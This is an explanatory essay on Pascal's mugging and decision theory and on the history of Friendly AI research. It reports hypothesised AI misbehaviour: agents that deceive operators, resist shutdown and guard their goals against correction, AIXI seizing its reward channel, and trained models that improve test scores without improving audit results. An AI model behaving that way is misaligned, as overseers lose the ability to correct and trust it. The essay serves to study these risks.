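# Friendly AI design and Pascal's mugging: how a powerful agent should treat tiny chances of huge payoffs

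## What is Pascal's mugging?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks you for a small sum of money, promising an enormous reward if you pay or threatening enormous harm if you refuse. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stakes are so large that multiplying them by the tiny chance that the story is true still gives more than you would lose by paying. By the standard theory of rational choice, you should therefore pay, but hardly anyone thinks you should.

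Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about the design of artificial intelligence, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*. He worried that a machine built on the standard theory would act on an offer that a person would dismiss. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) retold the problem as a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, in the journal *Analysis*. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, whose argument for believing in God has a similar structure.

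### Utility, probability and evidence

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, for how good it is for whoever is choosing. To get the expected utility of an action, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In standard theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates expected utility with a coin game. It costs one dollar to play, heads pays three dollars, tails pays nothing, and every dollar is worth the same to you. You end up either two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, each with probability 1/2, so the expected utility of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2. Not playing has an expected utility of 0, so you should play. If heads paid only two dollars, the expected utility of playing would also be 0, and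 the two choices would be equally good.

That calculation assumed the coin was fair. Suppose instead that you think it might have heads on both sides, and before any toss you put the odds of that at 1 to 1,000. This is your prior, the probability you give a hypothesis before you see the evidence in question. Then the coin lands heads ten times in a row. A two-headed coin always does that, while a fair coin does it once in 1,024 tries, so the evidence is 1,024 times more probable if the coin is two-headed than if it is fair. Multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio gives 1,024 to 1,000, or about even. The probability of heads on the next toss is now about 3/4, and the one-dollar game is worth about a dollar and a quarter to you instead of fifty cents.

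Strong evidence is easier to get than it sounds. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggests tossing a coin 20 times and writing down the results. The exact sequence had a prior probability of 1 in 1,048,576, but you believe it occurred because you watched it happen. Each toss halves the probability, so it is convenient to count improbability in bits, where each halving is one bit and 20 bits is about one in a million.

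### The dialogue in the alley

In Bostrom's story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers Pascal a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will come to his house tomorrow with double its value. Pascal declines, and declines again when the mugger offers ten times its value. Asked how likely the mugger is to keep his word, Pascal says perhaps one in a thousand. The mugger then argues that Pascal should accept an offer of 2,000 times the wallet's value, since the expected payoff would be twice what he gives up.

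Pascal can reasonably reply that the more the thief promises, the less likely he is to deliver it. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, there may be a one-in-a-thousand chance that the thief comes back with 100 livres. The chance that he comes back with 20,000 is much lower, since he probably doesn't have that much.

So the mugger offers utility instead of money. He says he is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite amount of utility by magic. Pascal measures utility in happy days of life. He values 2,000 such days exactly twice as much as 1,000, sets no upper limit, and doesn't discount for risk or delay. He puts the probability that the man has these powers at one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), and the probability that the man has them and would also keep any promise he made, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶).

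After that it is arithmetic. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would be worth one expected day, which makes a fair swap. The mugger, feeling generous, promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸):

10¹⁸ days × 1/10¹⁶ = 100 expected days

Subtracting the one day that the wallet is worth leaves Pascal with an expected gain of 99 days. He hands over the wallet, although he estimates that only one in every 10 quadrillion such deals would give him anything back.

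Pascal's reasoning is suspect because he named one probability to cover every possible promise before he knew which promise he would get. He had been more careful with the livres. If he had lowered his estimate again on hearing the final offer, to one in 10¹⁹ for instance, the expected gain would have been a tenth of a day and he would have kept his wallet. Yudkowsky's version challenges the idea that a sensible person can always do this.

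### Five dollars or 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

Here the stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The Matrix is the simulated world in the film of that name, so he is claiming that our universe is a computer program and that he has access to the machine that runs it.

The arrows are a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1976 for numbers too big to write any other way. Each extra arrow stands for repeating the operation with one arrow fewer:

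- 3↑3 is ordinary exponentiation: 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3↑(3↑3), or 3²⁷, which is 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes.
- 3↑↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3).

A tower of four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits. A tower of five has more digits than the observable universe has atoms (roughly 10⁸⁰). 3↑↑↑↑3 is the last number in a sequence that starts with 3, where each later number is a tower of threes whose height is the number before it. The second number is a tower of three threes, or about 7.6 trillion. The third is a tower of that many threes, which is 3↑↑↑3. The full sequence has 3↑↑↑3 numbers.

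And it takes six characters to write down.

### How improbable can a story be?

Those six characters matter because the best-known formal theory of priors ties the probability of a hypothesis to the length of its description, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. This is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A row of a million zeros has a low complexity, since a short program can print "0" a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of around a million bits, because nothing much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. (The choice of programming language changes these figures, but for any two languages the difference never exceeds some fixed amount.) The number 3↑↑↑↑3 has a low complexity too, because a few lines of code would compute it, given an absurd amount of time and memory. Kolmogorov complexity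 ignores both time and memory, and Yudkowsky opened his 2007 post with this point.

The Solomonoff prior, based on Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, represents every computable hypothesis as a program and halves its probability for each extra bit of program length. A hypothesis with a complexity of K bits therefore gets a prior of about 2⁻ᴷ. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter defend this prior as a combination of Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts and Occam's razor, which favors the simplest.

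There is also a mathematical case for priors of this general type, set out in *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026). Suppose a predictor takes a weighted average of the forecasts of many hypotheses, one of which has starting weight w. Forecasts are scored by log loss, which is higher the less probability a forecast gave to what then happened. Whatever data arrive, the predictor's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most −log w, which is K bits if the weight is 2⁻ᴷ. So if the right program is 100 bits long and has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, an agent that starts out not knowing it will incur at most 100 bits more loss, over the whole of the future, than one that predicts with that program from the start.

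Sterkenburg is not persuaded that this makes the prior universal. Relying on it means assuming that the world follows some computable rule, which is hard to check. Actual computers also can't carry out the whole method. Sterkenburg borrows Hilary Putnam's argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic: for any computable predictor, you can compute a sequence of bits in which each bit is one the predictor rated no more likely than not. The predictor never learns that sequence, so no computable predictor learns every computable pattern. A real machine could only approximate the ideal, so Yudkowsky imagined an AI running "some bounded analogue" of it. Sterkenburg adds that most Bayesians do not think rationality dictates a prior. They require only that your probabilities be consistent with one another.

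Nobody has to accept the Solomonoff prior, but anyone who hopes to refuse the mugger by picking a different prior would have to pick one far from it.

### A googol and a googolplex

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky replaces the stranger's number with two that are easier to handle. Suppose the stranger offers to save a googol lives, 10¹⁰⁰, for five dollars. The expected number of lives saved is below one only if you give his story a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Since 2³³² is roughly 10¹⁰⁰, that means a complexity of more than about 332 bits.

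This is easy to believe, because 332 bits is only about 42 characters of plain text, and the program behind the stranger's story has to specify the physics of the higher universe, the stranger's mind and his reasons for making the offer. A short description in English can require a long program. It is simpler to say that Thor makes the lightning than to state Maxwell's equations, but a program that simulates Thor as a complete mind would be much longer than one that simulates electromagnetism. If the story takes, say, 432 bits, the expected number of lives saved is about 10⁻³⁰, and you can keep your five dollars.

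Then the stranger raises his offer to a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol. To cancel that, you need a complexity of about 3.3 googol bits, and even one googol is 10²⁰ times the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the story has barely changed. It has the same physics and the same stranger, with "10 to the power of" in front of the old number. If we allow a generous 20 extra bits for the addition, the complexity goes from 432 bits to 452, and the prior falls to about 10⁻¹³⁶. The expected number of lives saved is now 10 to the power of (a googol minus 136), and subtracting 136 from a googol makes no noticeable difference.

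| What is at stake | Size | Complexity that cuts the expected stake to one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Happy days in Bostrom's dialogue | 10¹⁸ | about 60 bits |
| A googol lives | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 332 bits |
| A googolplex lives | 10^(10¹⁰⁰) | about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits |
| 3↑↑↑↑3 lives | a tower of threes | about 1.6 times the same tower with one layer removed |

For 3↑↑↑↑3, the mismatch is larger than any analogy can convey. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

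The table also shows why Yudkowsky was unhappy with Bostrom's retelling. A complexity penalty shrinks probabilities exponentially, so a payoff has to grow by at least two rounds of exponentiation to outgrow it. A payoff of 10¹⁸ is far too small, because about sixty bits of complexity, less than eight characters of text, are enough to cancel it. Yudkowsky says he would happily give odds of less than 1 in 10¹⁸ that a random person is a "Matrix Lord". A reader who agrees may decide that Pascal just estimated too high a probability and that there is no deeper puzzle.

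I think this complaint is right about the sum and a little hard on the dialogue.

Bostrom's mugger gets Pascal to commit to a probability before making the offer, so he could have named any finite sum. This works against someone who keeps the probability fixed as the offer grows, and the googolplex example also works against someone who lowers it in step with the hypothesis's complexity. Yudkowsky's argument was aimed at the combination of two ordinary rules, one that penalises hypotheses for complexity and one that weighs outcomes by probability. An agent that follows both will let remote scenarios determine all its decisions, even if no mugger turns up, and in the worst case its expected utility is undefined. He also considered a "leverage penalty", which would reduce a hypothesis's prior probability according to how many people you could affect if it were true.

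### Pascal's wager and the St Petersburg game

The original wager comes from Pascal's unfinished notes, published in 1670 as part of the *Pensées*. You can wager for God or against God. If you wager for God and God exists, your reward is infinite. Every other outcome has a finite value. Let p be your probability that God exists, and f the value of wagering for God if God does not exist. The expected utility of wagering for God is (∞ × p) + f × (1 − p), which is infinite for any p above zero, while the expected utility of wagering against God is finite. So you should wager for God, however doubtful you are.

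Most of the famous objections to Pascal's wager use its infinite reward against it. Denis Diderot remarked that "An Imam could reason just as well this way". James Cargile imagined, for every real number, a God who likes contemplating that number best. If each offers an infinite reward, expected utility alone cannot rank them. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek pointed out that actions other than wagering for God can also have infinite expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with a coin. If you toss it to decide whether to wager for God, your expected utility is half of infinity, which is infinity. If you eat a hamburger instead, your expected utility is also infinite, as long as there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God anyway.

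None of this applies neatly to finite payoffs. In Bostrom's story, Pascal confesses his doubts about the mathematics of infinity just before he pays, and the mugger assures him that a mugger's powers are "strictly finite". If Pascal tosses a coin to decide whether to hand over the wallet, his expected surplus is 49.5 days instead of 99, so paying outright is better by his own estimates. Rival stories no longer tie automatically either. You can imagine a hidden being who will kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if you do pay, but the two threats cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Any difference between the probabilities, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else in the calculation.

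A strict atheist can escape Pascal's wager by giving God a probability of zero, and you can escape the mugging by doing the same with the mugger's claim. But then no evidence could ever change your mind. Updating on evidence multiplies your prior odds by a likelihood ratio, and zero times anything is zero, so you would have to go on disbelieving the mugger even if he tore open the sky in front of you.

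The St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in 1713, is a closer relative. You toss a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that takes n tosses, you win 2ⁿ dollars: two dollars for heads on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the expected winnings are

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

and this sum grows without limit. By expected value you should pay any finite price to play once, although three times out of four you will win no more than four dollars. Modern writers state the prizes in units of utility, so that it makes no difference if a rich player cares less about an extra dollar.

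In the St Petersburg game, as in the mugging, every prize is finite, and rare, huge prizes drive the expected value. But the game's expected value is infinite only if there is no limit on the number of tosses. With a limit of 40 tosses, the game is worth just 40 dollars. The mugger needs only a single finite promise. The odds in the game are also known from the coin, whereas the mugger's victim has to estimate the probability himself.

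That second contrast is less firm than it looks. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, since no bank is large enough to cover every prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts Hájek and Michael Smithson's reply that your expected utility is still infinite if you give any probability above zero to the offer being honest. You are then trying to judge how likely it is that a stranger with an unbelievable offer is telling the truth, rather than calculating the odds of coin tosses.

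## Why did some researchers set out to design a Friendly AI?

Yudkowsky came across Pascal's mugging while trying to work out how to design a safe artificial mind much smarter than any human. When he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, the original plan was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He examined that assumption and decided it was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to making such an AI safe. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.

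By then, Yudkowsky (2001) had named the problem and analyzed it at nearly book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. A Friendly AI is one that benefits people and doesn't harm them, once it is capable enough to make plans in the real world. The word describes how the machine behaves, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like the human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send the cars to whichever side actually produces fewer accidents, even if its programmers had backed the other one.

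He also ruled out solutions that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he expected AIs to improve far beyond the human level, and such safeguards would eventually fail. Nor should a designer count on restraining the AI by force. These restrictions make Pascal's mugging harder to fix, because a designer can't make the AI unable to imagine 3↑↑↑↑3 people or teach it that strangers never tell the truth.

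### Why the goals have to be right beforehand

The argument for this research begins with how a capable agent would pursue almost any goal. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, their research agenda for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. People are already using many of those resources, so an agent much more intelligent than we are would have a reason to take them, deceive its operators and resist being switched off, even without hatred of humans or lust for power.

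Intelligence alone would not give an AI good goals. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of an AI whose programmers train it to make humans smile. It might end up with a utility function that it can satisfy by covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. A superintelligent machine would probably realize that nobody wanted this, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that understanding what your maker intended doesn't make you want it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway.

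An agent that rewrites its own code will also normally try to keep its goals, because a future self with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. The usual illustration is Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Daniel Dewey, quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's list of research problems, *So You Want to Save the World*, found some hope in this, because if goals can survive self-improvement, an AI that starts out good can stay good. But an AI that wants smiley faces would protect that goal too, and Dewey thought a bad outcome was the default.

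If all of this is right, designers have to get the AI's goals right before it becomes powerful, because afterwards it will have both a reason and the means to stop them from correcting it. They also have to get its reasoning right by then. An AI could care about exactly the right people and still give everything it has to a stranger because of a story about 3↑↑↑↑3 of them. It would have no reason to fix this fault, since by its own calculation paying was correct.

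### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, as the basis for a Friendly AI's goals. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks you for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but you know it is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew better, which here is box B. He wanted a Friendly AI to act on people's volition rather than their literal requests.

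In Fred's case, the AI has to account for only one missing fact. For all of humanity, it would have to model each person and work out what that person would want if they knew more, had more time to think, and had more of the character they wish they had. It would also have to model how people influence one another as they change, because people grow up among others. Then it would find the wishes these extrapolated people share and act on those.

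Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to trust the result. The first is distance, which is how much explanation your present self would need before agreeing. Fred's distance is short, because opening the boxes would be enough to convince him. At a long distance, your present self would not understand your extrapolated wishes. The second is spread, which is high when the extrapolation could come out many different ways. The third is muddle, or self-contradiction. Fred would be muddled if he refused to discuss whether the diamond might be in box B, and was then indignant to find box A empty.

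Combining everyone's wishes would mean weighing how strong and clear each wish is, as well as how many people share it. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. It should also take much less agreement to stop the AI from doing something than to make it do something. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky would not have the AI fill our lives with cheesecake on that basis, but he would probably have it stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

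A plain expected-utility maximizer would multiply the huge value by 80 percent and start baking. So CEV includes a caution that the standard theory lacks, and Yudkowsky added another safeguard for a young Friendly AI. When spread and muddle get too high, the AI either leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down.

I doubt that these precautions solve Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky wrote them to deal with confusion about what people want, and the mugger causes no such confusion. Under extrapolation, everyone would agree that 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths are terrible. The problem is how much weight to give a tiny chance of them, and CEV has no special rule for that beyond whatever wiser people would say about it.

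Yudkowsky ranked choosing the AI's goals about midway in theoretical difficulty. He thought it was harder to design any framework for stable goals that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species. He complained that people argued about the content of Friendliness because it was fun, and compared this to planning the party after a revolution that nobody was yet in a position to win.

### Problems that fit on a blackboard

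Muehlhauser joined the Singularity Institute as an intern in April 2011 and was running it by 2012. His list sorts the open problems into safe architectures, safe goals and strategy. The architecture problems include finding a decision theory that stays consistent when an agent considers rewriting itself, and a utility function that survives a change in the agent's picture of the world. For example, if diamonds are defined by their atoms, it is unclear what the AI should do when it switches to a physics in which atoms are not basic. Another problem is choosing an ideal prior. Muehlhauser treats Solomonoff's method as perhaps the best available and asks for improvements. One would be a version that could consider universes with time machines and hypercomputers, which can compute things that no ordinary computer can, though this version would also give a mugger more possible threats to make.

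A first draft of the list went online in 2011, and one reader objected that Pascal's mugging was missing. The reader argued that until somebody solved that problem, a rational agent might have a nearly infinite incentive to use all its resources on escaping from the universe or something equally crazy. The finished list has an entry on how to add up value in an infinite universe but still has none on Pascal's mugging.

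Muehlhauser also wanted a more formal document. In *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* (2012) he budgeted two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other researchers. He wanted to keep much of the research agenda secret, for the same reason you might hide the DNA sequence of an artificial supervirus. He conceded that most of the work on architectures would make AI easier to build, especially unfriendly AI. But he thought researchers had to do it anyway, because nobody could build a Friendly AI without it.

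Soares and Fallenstein use chess to explain why they worked on idealized problems. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton, could not be a pure machine. He reasoned that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of all possible moves and works backwards from the endings. No computer can search the whole tree, but once you know the ideal, you can say what a practical chess program is approximating, and you have some grounds for trusting its shortcuts.

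For agents in general, the closest thing to Shannon's ideal is AIXI, a mathematical model by Marcus Hutter. At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a reward, then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, using a Solomonoff-type prior over the environments it might be in. No computer could run AIXI, but you can see from its equations how it would go wrong. Yudkowsky concluded that it would try to seize control of its own reward channel. He added that it might also drop an anvil on its own head, because the equations treat the agent as separate from its environment.

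Yudkowsky found Pascal's mugging in the same way. He could work out from the formula that an AI following it would hand over five dollars, so nobody had to build one to find out.

From the many problems of this type, Soares and Fallenstein chose theirs by four criteria:

- **Tractable.** Researchers could make progress immediately, without a smarter-than-human system to study.
- **Uncrowded.** They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because a lively field was already working on it.
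- **Focused.** The work should help people make AI safe, and not merely make it more capable.
- **Unsafe to delegate.** You could leave computer vision to a clever AI. You could not leave it the problem of how to stop clever AIs from manipulating you.

This led to six topics, one of which was decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein's main example is an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and recommends betrayal. But the two programs are identical, so they will make the same choice, and both would do better by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of what "would happen" if an agent acted differently that takes such links into account.

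Another topic was how an agent can trust a smarter successor. The agent can't check in advance everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It would like to reason that its own thinking is sound and that the successor thinks the same way. But theorems related to Gödel's show that a formal system becomes inconsistent if it assumes its own proofs are sound. The remaining topics were world-models for an agent that is part of the world it models, uncertainty about the results of known computations, tolerance of programmers' mistakes, and learning what people value.

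Of the criteria, focus is the one these topics meet least clearly. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that decision theory and the study of uncertain computations sound to some people like general AI research, and that progress on them might make it easier to build intelligent systems of any sort. Pascal's mugging seems to fit the criteria at least as well, but it is not among the six topics. Solving the copy problem would not solve it, because the mugger's victim already knows what would happen on each hypothesis. The problem arises when the victim multiplies a tiny probability by a huge payoff.

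### Why not build something like Google Maps?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he didn't recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligent AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a proof of its Friendliness. He still put the chance of disaster at more than 90 percent.

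Karnofsky's reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results. He quoted the programmer Wei Dai, who noted that cryptographers keep finding mistakes in security proofs or in the definitions of security those proofs use. Karnofsky could imagine other hidden faults. For instance, an AI might have fine goals but a flawed prior, and the flaw might become visible only after the AI had changed the world substantially. An agent vulnerable to Pascal's mugging would be an example.

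Karnofsky also rejected the premise that a very capable AI must be an agent with goals. Google Maps calculates the best route and shows it to you, and it has no overall quantity to maximize that would give it a reason to trick you. Karnofsky thought almost any software could work like this. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action scores highest, but the tool only displays its answer, while the agent carries it out. If he was right, the tool might advise you to pay Pascal's mugger, but you could ignore it. Karnofsky suggested that a powerful tool could also help people design and test a safe agent, which might make all the earlier theory unnecessary.

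His third objection was to the idea of a sudden jump from ordinary software to superintelligence. Specialized tools might transform the world first, and he compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. He doubted as well that good behavior had to be a separate achievement from intelligence. Programmers often call software intelligent because it does what they find helpful, so Friendliness might end up "baked in" without any special theory. He put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant at over 90 percent. (He also called one common argument for donating, that even a tiny chance of success would be enough, a form of Pascal's mugging.)

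Yudkowsky replied that "just show me the plan" is much harder to program than to say in English. The tool would need to understand what you want, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan among far more than it could ever check, and explain its choice. You couldn't verify yourself, for example, that a DNA sequence it gave you would produce a protein that cures cancer. If you programmed it to prefer plans that people understand or like, the plans that score best might be ones that mislead people. Yudkowsky thought that finding such faults would take the same skills as designing a Friendly agent, so the institute's research would be useful either way.

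He also disputed that software normally waits for approval. A car's stability control acts without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. In response to the 90 percent figure, he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance what all those experts would miss. He argued that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so. He denied expecting a proof to guarantee safety. He said that proving an AI's goals would stay stable gave it a chance of working, and that most of the difficulty was in proving the right thing.

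I think each of them was right about something important. Companies now run AI systems as agents that carry out long tasks, because people want the work done and not just a plan for it. But nobody programmed a utility function into these systems. Developers built them through machine learning and much trial and error, which is much closer to how Karnofsky expected software to develop.

In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Karnofsky that MIRI (2014) published, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, also objected to the claim that designers must build safety in from the ground up. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in the process they could add it. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it used a vision system that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was mostly content with opaque methods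 for perception, but he was nervous about using them to choose actions, especially changes to the AI's own code.

Much of this disagreement was about testing. Yudkowsky said that if you draw from the same barrel 1,000 times without a failure, you can trust the next draw. But releasing a superintelligence into the real world after 10,000 simulations is not another draw from the same barrel. Soares and Fallenstein give a small example, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced that result. Ordinary tests could also easily miss an AI's tendency to accept gambles with a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of paying off, unless someone thought to include a Pascal's mugging.

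### From proofs to treaties and training

MIRI concentrated on the theory of ideal agents from 2013 and moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. At the end of 2020, Soares reported that this newer effort had largely failed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* named public communication and policy change as the institute's new top priority. MIRI had become more doubtful that anyone would solve the alignment problem (the current name for what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI) in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

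In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described its main work up to about 2022 as technical research and its work since then as raising the alarm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes an agreement that would halt dangerous advances but leave people free to use current, safe AI. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) still make the old argument that a superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. They now want governments to prevent anyone from building such an AI.

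AI companies try to instill good values through training. They first train a network on a huge amount of text, then on examples of the behavior they want and feedback about its answers. Anthropic also uses a "constitution", a document setting out how its Claude models should act and why.

Results from 2026 suggest that this works unevenly. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior then fell almost to zero on a rather different test, which put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped. But training a model directly on cases resembling the test improved its test score without improving its results in separate audits. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, in *Interpretability team priorities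 update* (2026), wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts.

Soares and Fallenstein had raised a similar worry, that an AI that learned from examples of happy people might learn to value simple animatronic figures that mimic happiness. The failures of 2026 are much milder, but good behavior in training is still weak evidence of how an AI will behave in unfamiliar situations, such as an offer of a googolplex lives for five dollars. No one wrote a prior or a utility function into Claude that you could inspect, as Yudkowsky inspected the equations of AIXI, so you have to test it with a mugging to find out how it responds.

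## Why is the problem worse for a machine that follows its calculations?

Most people laugh at the mugger's offer. They assume he is "just a philosopher out for a fast buck" and keep their five dollars without working out the expected utility. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky worried about a machine that would work it out and act on the answer. A human servant can notice that an instruction is absurd and ask what you meant, but a chip doesn't check whether its code is reasonable. "An AI is its code," Yudkowsky wrote, so if the code multiplies utilities by probabilities and picks the highest total, no separate part of the machine can reject that total as ridiculous.

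A designer could give the machine a way to reject the result of such a calculation, but would have to know what rule it should follow. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, yet he couldn't state the rule behind this judgment. He may have been resisting an argument that anyone could use on him, avoiding any plan that loses in the most likely case, or ignoring very small probabilities. He had discussed a version of the puzzle with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006, and he still had no satisfactory answer when he published it in October 2007.

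A clever enough machine might try to solve the problem by changing its own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. (The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goal.) A mugger claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI pays. The AI would pay even if the probability that the mugger could do this were only 10⁻¹², so it might want to change its utility function to one under which paying is a bad deal.

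Changing itself to ignore threats could protect the AI from blackmailers who choose their victims carefully, since threatening an agent that won't give in is pointless. But the AI would judge the change by its present goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. By those goals, ignoring a threat that somebody makes anyway is a terrible mistake. The change also wouldn't help with tiny chances of huge payoffs that the AI thinks of by itself.

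### No mugger required

An agent with a Solomonoff prior gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, including those nobody has suggested to it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause nearly infinite suffering in some "real world" outside ours. The commenter types it anyway, because doing so could just as well save lives.

That is a good answer for a person, but it works for the machine only if the two probabilities match exactly, as with the mugger's threat and its imagined opposite. If the program for the deadly story is even one bit shorter, and nothing else offsets the difference, the machine will do whatever it can to avoid that row of keys.

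Some other scenario would still determine the agent's choice, though, because there is always one with a larger payoff. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky describes an agent whose decisions depend on scenarios with probabilities of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, in which its slightest action affects 3↑↑4 people. Even less probable scenarios with 3↑↑5 people then outweigh those, and so on, so the agent never reaches one that settles its decision.

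The same prior causes no such trouble when the agent only makes predictions. Under any hypothesis, the probability of rain tomorrow is between 0 and 1. So if all the strange hypotheses together have a weight of one in a million, they can change the forecast by at most one in a million. But they can change an expected utility by any amount, so an agent could forecast very well and still make terrible decisions.

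For example, imagine a machine that is deciding whether to press a key and has an endless list of hypotheses about what the key does. Each hypothesis is half as probable as the one before, but its stakes are four times as high. The outcome is good in the odd-numbered hypotheses and bad in the even-numbered ones.

| Story | Probability | Utility of pressing | Probability × utility | Running total |
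|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −16 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 64 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −256 | −16 | −10 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1,024 | 32 | 22 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −4,096 | −64 | −42 |

The probabilities add up to 1 and every utility is finite, but pressing the key has no expected utility, because the running total never settles on a value. A real machine would have to stop adding somewhere. If it stops after story 5, it presses the key, and if it stops after story 6, it doesn't. Adding more stories makes the total larger without making the decision more reliable.

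If every story were good news, the total would grow without limit, so the expected utility would be infinite. If utilities had to stay between −100 and 100, the total would settle at about 1.83, and the machine would press the key.

### AIXI's limited rewards

The quadrupling stakes in that table are arbitrary, so they don't show whether an agent with a sensible prior would get into this state. The natural agent to consider is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which by definition has the highest possible score on a measure of machine intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter devised. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this measure is an agent's expected total reward across all computable environments and tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones.

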